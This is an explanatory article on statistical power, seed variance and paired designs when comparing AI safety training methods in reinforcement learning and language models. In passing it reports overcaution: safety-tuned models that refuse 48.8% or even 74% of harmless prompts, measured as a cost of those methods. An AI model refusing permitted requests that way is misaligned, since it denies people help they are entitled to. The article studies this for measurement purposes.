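# Statistical power and paired designs in small-sample comparisons of AI safety methods

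## What a comparison of two safety methods measures

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. It matters in AI safety because much of the research compares safety methods. Researchers train several systems with each of two methods, test them all, and count how often each system does something unsafe. Many comparisons have only three to five trained systems per method, so few that chance can decide the result. A paired design matches each system trained with one method to a system trained with the other and analyses the differences within the pairs. If some of the chance variation is common to both members of a pair, it cancels in the difference, and the experiment needs fewer training runs for the same power.

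### What researchers compare

Many of these comparisons come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent, a program that learns by trial and error, tries to collect as much reward as it can. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second quantity, cost, which rises when the agent does something harmful. The agent must keep its expected cost within a limit while it pursues reward, and algorithms differ in how they enforce that limit. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such algorithms on simulated robots. It trained each algorithm ten times per task and judged the result by its average reward and cost over 128 test trials.

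Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, ran a smaller comparison in a driving simulator. One method was PPO-Lagrangian, a common baseline that penalises cost with a weight that rises when the agent exceeds its cost budget. The other added a reward bonus from a model that scores rendered images of the scene. In the hardest setting, they trained ten agents per method and tested each on 50 drives. The baseline agents exceeded the cost budget in 39.2% of drives, and the agents with the bonus did so in 26.0%.

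For language models, the usual question is how best to fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) so that it refuses harmful requests. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate written refusals, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares both with its own method, which links the model's internal representations of harmfulness and refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, attempts to trick the model into a harmful answer succeeded 15.7% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 6.7% after DPO and 9.2% after the paper's own method.

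All of these experiments have the same structure. An *arm* is one method and all the systems trained under it. A *run* is one trained system. An *evaluation episode* is one test trial, such as one drive or one answer to one prompt. The *violation rate* is the share of evaluation episodes in which the system does the unsafe thing.

A method can achieve a low violation rate by making a model less useful. The DPO model in the comparison by Chua and colleagues also refused 48.8% of the harmless prompts in a standard test, against 3.5% for their own method. In *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026), a recipe cut a model's unsafe answers from 26.26% to 0.14% but raised its refusals of safe prompts from 2% to 74%. Among driving agents, 28.6% of the drives with the image bonus had no safety penalty but almost no reward, against 5.2% for the baseline. A careful comparison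 therefore reports usefulness as well as safety, and the statistical methods are much the same for both.

### What a random seed controls

A seed is the number that a random number generator starts from, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. The training seed can determine a neural network's initial weights, which are the numbers inside it before training starts, and the order of the training data. In reinforcement learning, it can also determine which actions the agent tries at random (exploration) and the chance events in the environment, such as where the other cars appear. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) compares the agent's starting state to nature and its later experience to nurture.

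Language models add randomness through token sampling, in which the model draws each next word fragment, or token, from a probability distribution. Sampling happens during some kinds of training and again at test time, where it has its own seed. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), for example, tested each of four finished models on 876 harmful prompts under five sampling seeds. Changing these test-time seeds can change a trained model's answers but not its training.

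One source of chance is enough to produce most of the spread between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the final loss (prediction error) of small language models, with five models for each condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both initial weights and data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights did and 0.0072 when only the order did. This is probably because training amplifies small disturbances, whatever their source. Ordinary tests can also fail to detect the effect. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), both sources left accuracy on familiar inputs unchanged but shifted behaviour on unfamiliar ones, often by 10% or more. This is a problem for safety work because many safety tests consist of unusual inputs.

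A seed does not always control everything that a researcher expects it to. The three seeds in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) changed the initial weights but left the data in the same order. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), a bug kept the seed from reaching the training code, so three DPO runs with different seeds each scored exactly 51.18%. Some variation can also remain when every seed is fixed. *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of image generators, describes 24 such retrainings, in which parallel processors still added up numbers in slightly different orders.

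### Two kinds of claim

The claim that one method is safer than another is about all the models the two methods would produce if run repeatedly, while the claim that one trained model is safer than another is only about those two models. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), who trained the language model BERT 25 times for *The MultiBERTs*, call the trained model the *artifact* and the method the *procedure*. Patterson and colleagues compare the distinction to that between one laboratory rat and its subspecies. A single rat that runs a maze quickly is weak evidence about the subspecies.

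The claim about two models can be tested by running more test episodes, without retraining either model. Suppose that one model violates in 12% of all possible episodes and the other in 8%. With 100 episodes each, the measured difference will typically miss the true 4 points by about 4 points, which is too large an error for the comparison to be useful. With 10,000 episodes each, it will typically miss by about 0.4 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) addresses this setting, in which the models are fixed and the test questions are a random sample from a larger population. This setting suits a company that has two models and must deploy one.

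The claim about methods needs more training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, compared recipes for teaching models to reason in Greek. They at first attributed each gap in scores to the recipe, which assumes that the same recipe would score the same twice. When they retrained one configuration and changed only the seed, its score moved by 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or recipe that they had measured. A longer test would not have helped, because the trained models really did differ.

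Researchers still confuse the two claims. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) covers 16 configurations with one seed each. It defends using a single seed partly by arguing that greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token) makes the safety scores "exact reads of each checkpoint". That may be true, but an exact score for one model doesn't show what score another seed would produce. The paper's better arguments are that the result recurs across all 16 configurations and that the drop exceeds 68 percentage points.

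### The running example

Suppose method A violates in 12% of episodes on average and method B in 8%. These are averages over all the runs each method could produce, so B is safer by 4 percentage points. Each run also has its own true violation rate, which an endless test would show. Suppose these rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points for each method. Roughly two thirds of A's runs then have rates between 8% and 16%, and two thirds of B's between 4% and 12%. If someone picks one run of each method at random, A's run is safer about one time in four.

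The 4 points are an assumption, but not an extreme one. Tetteh and Fleming trained a second set of agents with the same configuration, and the rate of very costly drives differed by 6.8 to 8.2 points between the sets. Those are averages over several runs, and single runs vary more. For language models, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a case where the same fine-tuning led to a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

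Nobody observes a true rate. Researchers test each run on a finite number of episodes, here 100, and the test adds noise. In symbols, for run i of one arm and its episodes j = 1, …, m:

- pᵢ = μ + uᵢ. The run's true rate pᵢ is the method's average μ plus the run's own luck uᵢ, which has mean 0 and variance τ² (the between-run variance).
- xᵢⱼ = 1 with probability pᵢ, and 0 otherwise. Each episode ends in a violation or it does not.
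- rᵢ = (xᵢ₁ + … + xᵢₘ) / m. The measured rate is the share of violations among m episodes.
- Var(rᵢ) = τ² + s², where s² ≈ μ(1 − μ)/m is the within-run variance.

Statisticians call such a model nested because episodes are grouped within runs and runs within methods. For method A, the within-run variance is 0.12 × 0.88 / 100 = 0.001056, which gives a standard deviation of 3.2 points. For method B, it is 0.08 × 0.92 / 100 = 0.000736, or 2.7 points. The example rounds both to 3 points. The between-run and within-run variances add, so a run's measured rate has a variance of 4² + 3² = 25 and a standard deviation of 5 points. Testing each run on unlimited episodes would remove only the within-run variance, lowering the standard deviation from 5 points to 4.

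Episodes nested in the same run are not independent, because they share that run's luck. Counting these repeated measurements as if they were independent runs is called *pseudoreplication*, and it understates the uncertainty of a comparison. With five runs per arm and 100 episodes per run, an analyst who assumes 500 independent trials per arm will expect the difference between the arms to be off by about 1.9 points, when the correct figure is 3.2. An observed difference of 4 points would then be reported as statistically significant when it is inconclusive. Tetteh and Fleming avoid this mistake by resampling whole training seeds when they compute the uncertainty of a difference in rates.

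### The basic statistical terms

The *standard error* of an estimate is the standard deviation it would have across many repeats of the whole experiment. With five runs per arm, the average of one arm has a standard error of 5/√5 = 2.2 points, and the difference between the two arms' averages has a standard error of √(25/5 + 25/5) = 3.2 points.

A *95% confidence interval* is a range computed by a rule that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. In large samples it extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Small samples need a larger multiplier because the spread is uncertain. Patterson and colleagues give 2.262 for ten runs and 4.303 for three. Three runs of method B would give about 8% plus or minus 12 points. For the difference between two arms of five runs each, the multiplier is 2.31, and an observed difference of 4 points has an interval from about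 −3 to +11. Having few test episodes also widens the interval. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) gives an interval from 24% to 76% for a refusal rate of 50% on ten prompts.

A *false positive* is a reported difference between two methods that are equal. Researchers by convention set their tests so that this happens in 5% of comparisons between equal methods.

The *effect size* is how large the difference is. In the example it is 4 percentage points. Dividing that by the standard deviation of a measured rate, 5 points, gives 4/5 = 0.8, which can be compared between experiments that use different scales.

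*Power* depends on the effect size, the spread, the number of runs and the false-positive rate the researcher accepts. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) describes it as the counterpart of statistical significance. In the running example, with five runs per arm and an ordinary two-sided t-test at the 5% level, power is about 20%, so about four in five such experiments would miss method B's real advantage.

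The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true difference that a design can detect with a stated power, usually 80%. With five runs per arm, it is about 10 percentage points, so Method B would have to reduce violations from 12% to about 2% for this experiment to detect the difference with that power.

### Why small samples are normal

Most researchers who compare safety methods use fewer than ten runs per arm. The constrained reinforcement learning comparison in *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses five seeds, and the comparison of safety fine-tuning methods in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) uses three. The main experiments in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) use a single seed, as do those of López-Ávila and colleagues. Chua and colleagues report a single run for each row of their main table, although they repeated their own method on three seeds.

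Most comparisons use few training runs mainly because runs are expensive. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports that one full cycle of safety training for a language model takes 232 to 240 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Two arms of five runs each would take about 2,400. *ThinkSafe* (2026) cites the computation required as its reason for omitting error bars across training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per arm to confirm their largest effect and about 40 to confirm one half that size, but they could not afford either. In reinforcement learning, the simulator is often the bottleneck. The full set of experiments by Tomilin and colleagues took two weeks on one processor with their fast simulator and would have taken close to a year with the older standard one.

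Cost is a weaker reason for doing few training runs when the models are small. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* included roughly 232 training runs, and computing for the whole study cost about $705.

Serious failures are also rare, and a larger budget helps less with that problem. If a test of m episodes shows no violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3/m at 95% confidence (the rule of three). For example, 100 episodes without a violation are compatible with a rate of 3%. Whole training runs can also fail rarely. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of agents trained with DQN, a standard algorithm, did very badly on a simple navigation task while the rest did well. At that rate, the chance that no run fails this way is about 60% with ten runs and 77% with five.

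## How much deep reinforcement learning results vary between seeds

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the agent's actions. The results depend heavily on the training seed, partly because the agent generates its own training data. A small early difference between two runs leads the agents to act differently, so they collect different data and learn different things from it. Researchers have measured the resulting spread since at least 2017, at first with ten runs per algorithm and later with a hundred. Most of them measured reward, and comparable measurements of safety are rarer.

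### One algorithm that looked like two

The best-known demonstration is by Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the agent's behaviour, on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward by running. The ten runs differed only in their seeds. The researchers split them into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves (reward plotted against training time) within each group. The two averages were far enough apart to look like results from different algorithms. A two-sample t-test, averaged over the whole of training, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016, which would normally count as strong evidence of a real difference.

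There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and in some of them the two groups will look very different by chance. The experiment therefore shows that five runs per arm can mislead badly, but not how often they do.

Henderson and colleagues also found that the spread depends on both the algorithm and the task. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, five runs of the algorithm TRPO averaged a reward of 2,965, with a 95% interval from 2,854 to 3,076. Five runs of another algorithm, DDPG, averaged 1,632, with an interval from 607 to 2,370. With a spread that large, even big differences are inconclusive. On a walking robot, a third algorithm, ACKTR, scored 44% higher than DDPG, but the interval for the improvement ran from −81% to +112%.

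Published results at the time were based on few runs. The supplement to the preprint *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) lists the number of runs for seven papers. Three used five runs, one used three, and one used between three and nine. The other two reported only their best runs, the top five in one paper and the top two or three in the other. An earlier workshop paper, *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017), mentions that several well-known codebases included a search for the best seed.

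Reporting only the best runs can create an apparent improvement where none exists. In the running example, a run's measured violation rate has a standard deviation of 5 points. If a researcher trained five runs of method A and reported only the two safest, their average would typically be about 7.9% instead of 12%. Method A would then look as safe as method B, which averages 8% without selection.

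### A hundred runs of each Atari algorithm

Atari 100k is a benchmark of 26 video games in which an agent may take only 100,000 steps per game, or two to three hours of play. Most published results on it came from three or five runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained five leading algorithms 100 times each on every game. They scored each run over 100 evaluation episodes and rescaled the scores so that random play earned 0 and an average human 1. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100 to see what a study with fewer runs might have reported.

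The usual summary of an algorithm was its median score across the 26 games, which varied widely between sets of runs. Published results from five runs each had put an algorithm called OTR ahead of one called DER, but the larger sample suggested DER was better. Published figures had also put a third algorithm, CURL, ahead of DER, but the new runs strongly supported the opposite order.

The second reversal came mainly from a difference in scoring rather than from seeds. CURL's published result came from 20 runs, more than any of the other four algorithms had. But its developers used a scoring procedure based on the maximum score, while most others reported scores at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way as CURL, DER came out far ahead. More runs would not have fixed this, because they reduce random error but not measurement bias.

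Other benchmarks had similar problems. On six robot control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones their developers claimed to have beaten. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, several claimed improvements had only a 50–70% chance of beating the older algorithm on a randomly chosen game, and one had a 40–50% chance.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how many runs are enough by comparing an algorithm with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Using medians, they needed about 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement and about 100 to detect a 10% improvement. Many researchers had believed that 20 or 30 runs were enough. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that this benchmark needs 50 to 100, which they considered too expensive for most projects.

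They therefore proposed summarizing results with the *interquartile mean*, which pools the scores from all runs and all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. A single game with an enormous score can dominate an ordinary mean, and a median stays the same even if an agent scores zero on almost half of the games. The interquartile mean is less vulnerable to either problem, and it needs far fewer runs than the median to detect a given improvement.

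### The size and shape of the spread

The variation that matters for a comparison like the running example is how much an algorithm varies on one task, and averages over many games reveal little about that. To measure it directly, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO (which PPO-Lagrangian builds on) and SAC, another common algorithm, 100 times on each of 59 robot control tasks. They also trained two newer algorithms, TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, on 48 of the tasks.

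Spread here means the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs, as a share of the range of scores on the task. On the 21 tasks where all four algorithms could learn something, the average gap was 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC, 18% for TD-MPC2 and 12% for TD-MPC. The gap never exceeded 5% in the same study's experiments with ordinary image classifiers. On a task in which a robot has to stand up, PPO's runs scored from about 200 to 900 points out of 1,000.

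These scores average the reward over the whole of training, which lowers the score of a run that learns slowly but ends well. When Tanaka and Mahmood counted only the last 100,000 steps, the gap rose to 33% for PPO and 25% for SAC, so slow learning does not explain the spread.

The shape of the distribution also matters. The running example assumes that runs follow a bell curve, but a standard test rejected that assumption for about two thirds of the PPO and SAC results. Some distributions had a long tail on one side, and others had two separate peaks. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of PPO runs failed and the rest succeeded.

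A distribution with two peaks could produce a split like the one Henderson and colleagues found. If 30% of an algorithm's runs fail and a researcher trains two groups of five, there is about a 16% chance that one group will contain no failures and the other at least two. The groups' averages will then be far apart, even though both used the same algorithm.

The error bars in many papers would not show this pattern. A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the mean, so it narrows as runs are added, while the spread between runs stays about the same. With 100 runs, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation. For the pendulum task, even a band of one standard deviation around the mean did not include the failed runs. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend plotting every run and marking the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

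### Rare failures

A sample of five runs will usually include at least one failure if the failure rate is 30%, but usually won't if the rate is 5%. About 5% of DQN runs fail on Puddle World, the navigation task from the first section, so a sample of ten runs has about a 60% chance of containing no failures (0.95¹⁰).

In an example from Patterson and colleagues, ten runs that all went well gave an average far above the true one, which they had estimated from 250 runs. The ten runs also had similar results, so the uncertainty looked small, and four of the intervals they computed missed the true average. One very cautious method gave an interval that included the true average but covered most of the possible range. With that method, they needed as many as 1,000 runs to tell DQN from another algorithm, compared with 30 for an ordinary bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the runs.

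Patterson and colleagues report that about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals and about 30 for an accurate average. Twenty looks optimistic. At a failure rate of 5%, 20 runs contain no failures 36% of the time, and 30 runs contain none 21% of the time. An interval from a sample with no failures has the same flaw as the interval from ten good runs. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 59 runs.

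### What the interquartile mean leaves out

Researchers sometimes apply the interquartile mean to the runs of a single task because it gives stable results with few runs. Patterson and colleagues object that it is stable because it throws away the extremes, which may be an algorithm's failures. They saw rare catastrophic runs of DQN in nearly every environment they tested. In Lunar Lander, where the agent should land a spacecraft, some agents flew away and lost reward until the episode ended. In Cliff World, some got stuck in a corner in every episode, and a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately.

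The worst runs matter most in a safety comparison. Suppose that 19 of 20 runs violate a safety constraint in 8% of episodes and the last one does so in 60%. The mean violation rate is 10.6%, but the interquartile mean is 8%, the same as if all 20 runs had a rate of 8%. A developer who trains and deploys one agent with this method has a one in twenty chance of deploying one as unsafe as the worst run.

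According to Patterson and colleagues, who accept the point, the researchers who proposed the statistic reply that they meant it for combining results across many environments. Some Atari games are nearly trivial and others nearly impossible, so extreme scores often reflect the choice of games more than the quality of the algorithm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses the statistic this way, as its main measure across many Atari games, so that a few runs with unusually high scores don't make an algorithm look better than it typically is.

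The reply is convincing for rankings of game-playing algorithms, but less so for a safety benchmark with many tasks. The pooled calculation still discards the lowest quarter of all scores, which can easily include a failed run on an ordinary task. Such a benchmark needs a separate report of its worst runs.

Some recent work reports worst-case results. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports interquartile means over ten training seeds, with 1,000 evaluation episodes per run. It also gives the largest violation in any of the 10,000 episodes and the share of safe episodes in the worst run. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also recommends reporting worst cases for safety-critical tasks. It suggests the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss among outcomes beyond a chosen percentile, such as the worst 5%. This is practical for episodes,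 which take little compute, but harder for training runs, since 5% of ten runs is half a run.

### Safe reinforcement learning with 20 seeds

Tomilin and colleagues used their fast simulator, CRAX, to measure how much results in safe reinforcement learning depend on the number of seeds. They trained seven safe algorithms and ordinary PPO on the easiest level of eight tasks, with 20 seeds for each pairing of algorithm and task, for a total of 1,280 runs. For each pairing, they computed a 95% confidence interval around the average final score and expressed its half-width as a percentage of that average. They averaged these percentages over the eight algorithms and over reward and cost.

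Across the tasks, the half-width of the confidence interval was about 90% of the average score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. After that, each further seed made little difference on most tasks. Part of the early narrowing comes from the small-sample multiplier, which falls from 4.30 with three seeds to 2.78 with five. If the multiplier had stayed the same, the half-width would have fallen only from 40% to a little over 30%.

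The averages combine tasks with very different half-widths. With ten seeds, the number Tomilin and colleagues chose for their main results, the half-width was about 5% on two navigation tasks. It was around 30% on three harder tasks, in which agents had to push a block, walk with some legs raised or step around hazards. The hardest tasks still had intervals of about 30% with 20 seeds, because agents occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

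A half-width of 30% from 20 runs implies a standard deviation of about 64% of the average. In the running example, method B averages 8% with a standard deviation of 5 points, or 62% of the average. This spread is similar to that of a hard task in CRAX and much larger than that of an easy one.

Three seeds gave a falsely narrow interval on two tasks: Reacher Reach, in which a robot arm has to reach a target without touching hazards, and Point Push, the task with the block. The first three runs happened to agree but the next 17 did not, so the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three. If runs followed a bell curve, this would happen only about 3% of the time for a single algorithm, and it should be much rarer for an average over eight. A more likely explanation is that most runs agree and a few fail. A researcher who stopped at three seeds could not have detected the problem from the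 interval.

Tomilin and colleagues tested five of the algorithms twice on Reacher Reach, with the same listed settings and training length. They used three seeds when searching for good settings and ten for the main results.

| Algorithm | Average reward, three seeds | Average reward, ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 120.7 | 149.4 |
| PPO-PID | 67.9 | 89.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 56.8 | 100.2 |
| P3O | 31.4 | 98.6 |
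| PPO-Sauté | 24.8 | 176.6 |

PPO-Sauté moved from last place to first, and its cost was within the limit both times. All five algorithms did better in the main results, so an unlisted difference in the set-up may be partly responsible. Still, someone who chose an algorithm from the three-seed results would have rejected the one that did best with ten seeds.

CRAX's percentages combine reward and cost, so they do not show how much safety varies on its own. Cost appears to be less stable than reward. Tetteh and Fleming compared five pairs of repeated training runs and found that reward differed by up to 47%. In four of the pairs, cost differed by more than a factor of two at some point during training. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), which also trains simulated drivers, states that repeating its experiments with the same seeds should reproduce reward within 1% and cost within 15%. It attributes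 the larger figure to collisions, which either happen or do not. These figures are smaller than the differences Tetteh and Fleming measured, but they are expectations rather than measurements.

### How many seeds researchers use now

In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that deep reinforcement learning studies usually used three to ten runs, and most recent safe reinforcement learning papers use a similar number. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages its results over five seeds. *Seeing Before Colliding* uses three or five, depending on the task. Tetteh and Fleming used three, five and ten seeds for driving tasks of increasing difficulty. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses ten throughout.

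How researchers analyse these runs can make the evidence look stronger than it is. *Seeing Before Colliding* computes its confidence intervals by resampling individual episodes, a form of pseudoreplication, though it acknowledges that several of its differences are not statistically significant. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* makes a smaller error by using the large-sample multiplier for its 99% intervals. With ten runs, such an interval captures the true average about 97% of the time.

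*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains agents from recorded data and reports its main results for three seeds. As a check, it repeats the analysis with six seeds and finds similar rewards and costs. But the six include the original three, so the two sets of results would tend to agree even if the new runs were somewhat different. Comparing the first three runs with the three new ones would have been a stricter test.

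A few studies use many more seeds. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) trains 30 runs per method and sets a limit of 2% on the probability of a violation. Besides the average, it reports the percentage of runs that stay within the limit over the second half of training, which reveals failed runs that an average could hide. Thirty runs are still few for estimating this percentage. Even if all 30 stayed within the limit, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate would be about 10% by the rule of three.

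## How much safety-trained language models vary between runs

A reinforcement learning agent usually learns from scratch, so one training seed covers all of its training. Developers build a language model in stages, each with its own source of randomness. The *pretraining seed* sets the model's initial weights and the order of the large body of text it first learns from. The *fine-tuning seed* affects the later training that teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, often only by shuffling the examples. The *sampling seed* affects which answer the finished model gives at test time. The first two contribute to between-run variance and the third to within-run variance.

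Few researchers vary both training seeds and the sampling seed. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) did so in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, drawing 20 answers to every prompt. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* varies the fine-tuning seed and, in a separate experiment, the sampling seed. *The Instability of Safety* varies only the sampling seed and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) varied only the sampling seed, as a substitute for retraining, which they could not afford.

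### Five copies of the same fine-tuned model

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports experiments on two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. The researchers fine-tuned each on two sets of 14,624 harmless instructions and answers, repeating every run with five seeds and saving the model after each of five passes through the data. They then gave the saved models 440 harmful requests and recorded the share that each model fulfilled, which they call its harmfulness score.

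The score mentioned in the first section, 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, comes from the Llama model after four passes through one of the datasets. The researchers measured it at a temperature of 0.7, so the gap reflects randomness in both training and sampling. At temperature zero (greedy decoding), nearly all the differences between the five copies come from training.

A rough calculation suggests that sampling explains only part of the 9-point spread. With 440 requests and a score near 0.78, sampling alone gives a standard deviation of at most 2 points, so five scores would typically span less than 5 points. But the usual spread is smaller than 9 points, because the researchers singled this case out as the most extreme of 40 combinations of model, dataset, training length and temperature.

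The main result is much larger than this noise. Fine-tuning on harmless data made the models substantially more harmful in every case. Smaller effects are less certain. The Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges for the five seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who tested only one model might have found the opposite.

### Repeating the pretraining

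Researchers rarely vary the pretraining seed because pretraining takes so much compute. Chang and colleagues report that another group pretrained ten models with 7 billion parameters, and each took about 15,000 GPU-hours. To avoid this, Chang and colleagues used a public collection of models with 1 billion parameters, which has three pretraining runs for each of 25 data recipes (ways of choosing and filtering the training text). They gave two copies of each of these 75 models the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples. They then tested the resulting 150 models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in a trick meant to get past the model's safeguards.

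Among models trained with the same recipe, the average non-refusal rate had a standard deviation of 3.44 percentage points. The recipes' own averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the rate varied about as much between runs as between choices of data. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, they ranked them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the averages of all six models per recipe. Averaging over three pretraining runs reduced the standard error from 3.44 to 1.99 points.

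The 3.44 points are close to the running example's between-run standard deviation of 4 points. However, the running example's spread is larger relative to its average. Its violation rates are 12% and 8%, while these models answered about 53% of the jailbreak prompts according to the automatic judge, or 28% after correcting for the judge's errors.

Chang and colleagues also estimated how much each source contributed to the variance in average rates. The data recipe accounted for 49%, the pretraining run for 32% and the fine-tuning seed for 19%, though all three estimates are uncertain. On these figures, the fine-tuning seed produces a little over a third of the variance between models of one recipe, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points. A researcher who fine-tunes several copies of one pretrained model observes only the variation from the fine-tuning seed, so the results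 apply to that pretrained model, and another one made from the same data might respond differently.

### Similar averages, different weaknesses

Two models can fail equally often but on different prompts. To measure this, Chang and colleagues calculated how often each model answered each jailbreak prompt and correlated these rates between pairs of models. They corrected the correlations for the noise from sampling only 20 responses per prompt, so two identical models would have a correlation of 1.

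Two models with the same pretraining run and different fine-tuning seeds had a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for different pretraining runs on the same data, and slightly further, to 0.779, for runs on different data. This order held for all 25 recipes. Changing the data therefore had much less effect on which prompts a model failed than changing the pretraining run did, although it had a large effect on how often the model failed.

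Models varied even when pretraining reused the same seed. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, and the resulting models had an average correlation of only 0.844 with the original run's models and with each other.

The differences are large enough to change which attack looks most dangerous. Some of the prompts came from 91 attack templates, standard wrappers that work with many harmful requests. The same template was the most successful on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the data. When one template's success rate was 10 to 20 percentage points higher than another's, the order reversed in 2.2% of cases with a new fine-tuning seed and in 25.3% with a new pretraining run.

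Variation between pretraining runs is a problem for prompt-by-prompt comparisons. Suppose a researcher has one model from each of two methods, built on separate pretraining runs, and lists the attacks that only the second model resists. Much of that list could change if the researcher repeated either pretraining run, even if both average violation rates stayed the same. Testing the two models on thousands of prompts would not reveal this.

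The list of prompts that get past a model should be more stable if both methods start from the same pretrained model, but it can still change. Of the prompts that got past one model at least nine times in ten, only 75% got past a copy fine-tuned with a different seed at least that often. Some of these changes come from sampling noise around the cut-off. Showing that a method stops a particular attack requires several training runs, even if the method's average violation rate is well established.

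It is unclear how far these numbers apply to frontier models. All 150 models are small and received the same kind of safety training, and nobody has run the same experiment on much larger models. However, the gap between shared and separate pretraining runs also appeared at 150 million and 300 million parameters, and it persisted when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data.

### Answers that change from one sample to the next

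A finished model can also refuse a request once and comply the next time. *The Instability of Safety* reports how often this happened in four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. An automatic judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 answers. With the temperature fixed and only the seed changing, the share was 5% to 12% at temperature zero and 13% to 24% at temperature one. These percentages depend on the number of answers, since a prompt's label has more chances to change in 20 answers than in five. Counting partial compliance as refusal lowers the 20-answer average across models from 24.9% to 11.4%.

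Some of the changes came from the judge. At temperature zero, 81 prompts received inconsistent labels for Qwen 2.5, one of the models. In at least nine of those cases, the model had given identical answers all five times.

The study recommends at least three answers per prompt, and ten or more for decisions about deployment or when pooling several temperatures. One answer is enough at temperature zero. In its test on Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority label of all 20 answers for 92.5% of prompts. Agreement rose to 95.1% with three answers and 97.8% with ten.

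These recommendations are for judging individual prompts. A model's average rate varies much less, because changes on different prompts partly cancel. At temperature one, about 7% of Llama's answers differed from the most common label for their prompt. Across 876 prompts, this inconsistency gives the average rate a standard deviation of less than 1 point, compared with 3.44 points between models in the experiment by Chang and colleagues. The models and tests differ, but the comparison suggests that sampling is often the smaller source of error when a test has many prompts.

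### Why more answers do not replace more training runs

Manoranjan and colleagues wanted models to answer sensitive questions more helpfully without becoming less safe. Their method has a model rewrite its own answers and then fine-tunes it on the better ones. They applied it to seven models but lacked the resources to retrain each from several seeds. Instead, they had two of the fine-tuned models answer the same 50 prompts five times.

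A judge preferred the fine-tuned Llama model's answers to the original model's 89.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points across the five repeats. For Phi-4 the figures were 70.7% and 3.1 points. Manoranjan and colleagues reasonably conclude that sampling noise alone does not explain their results, but they acknowledge that the check is no substitute for retraining.

Repeated tests of a single training run all share that run's deviation from the method's average. Suppose a researcher trains one run of method B in the running example and tests it five times, each on 100 new episodes. The results will have a standard deviation of about 3 points, so their average will appear to have a standard error of 3/√5 = 1.3 points. Its real standard error as an estimate of method B's average is √(4² + 3²/5) = 4.2 points. More tests can never reduce this below 4 points, the standard deviation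 between training runs.

The researcher also can't estimate the between-run variance from the repeated tests, and so can't correct for it. Five separately trained runs, each tested once, would lower the standard error to the 2.2 points given in the first section, and their spread would give a direct but rough estimate of how much runs vary.
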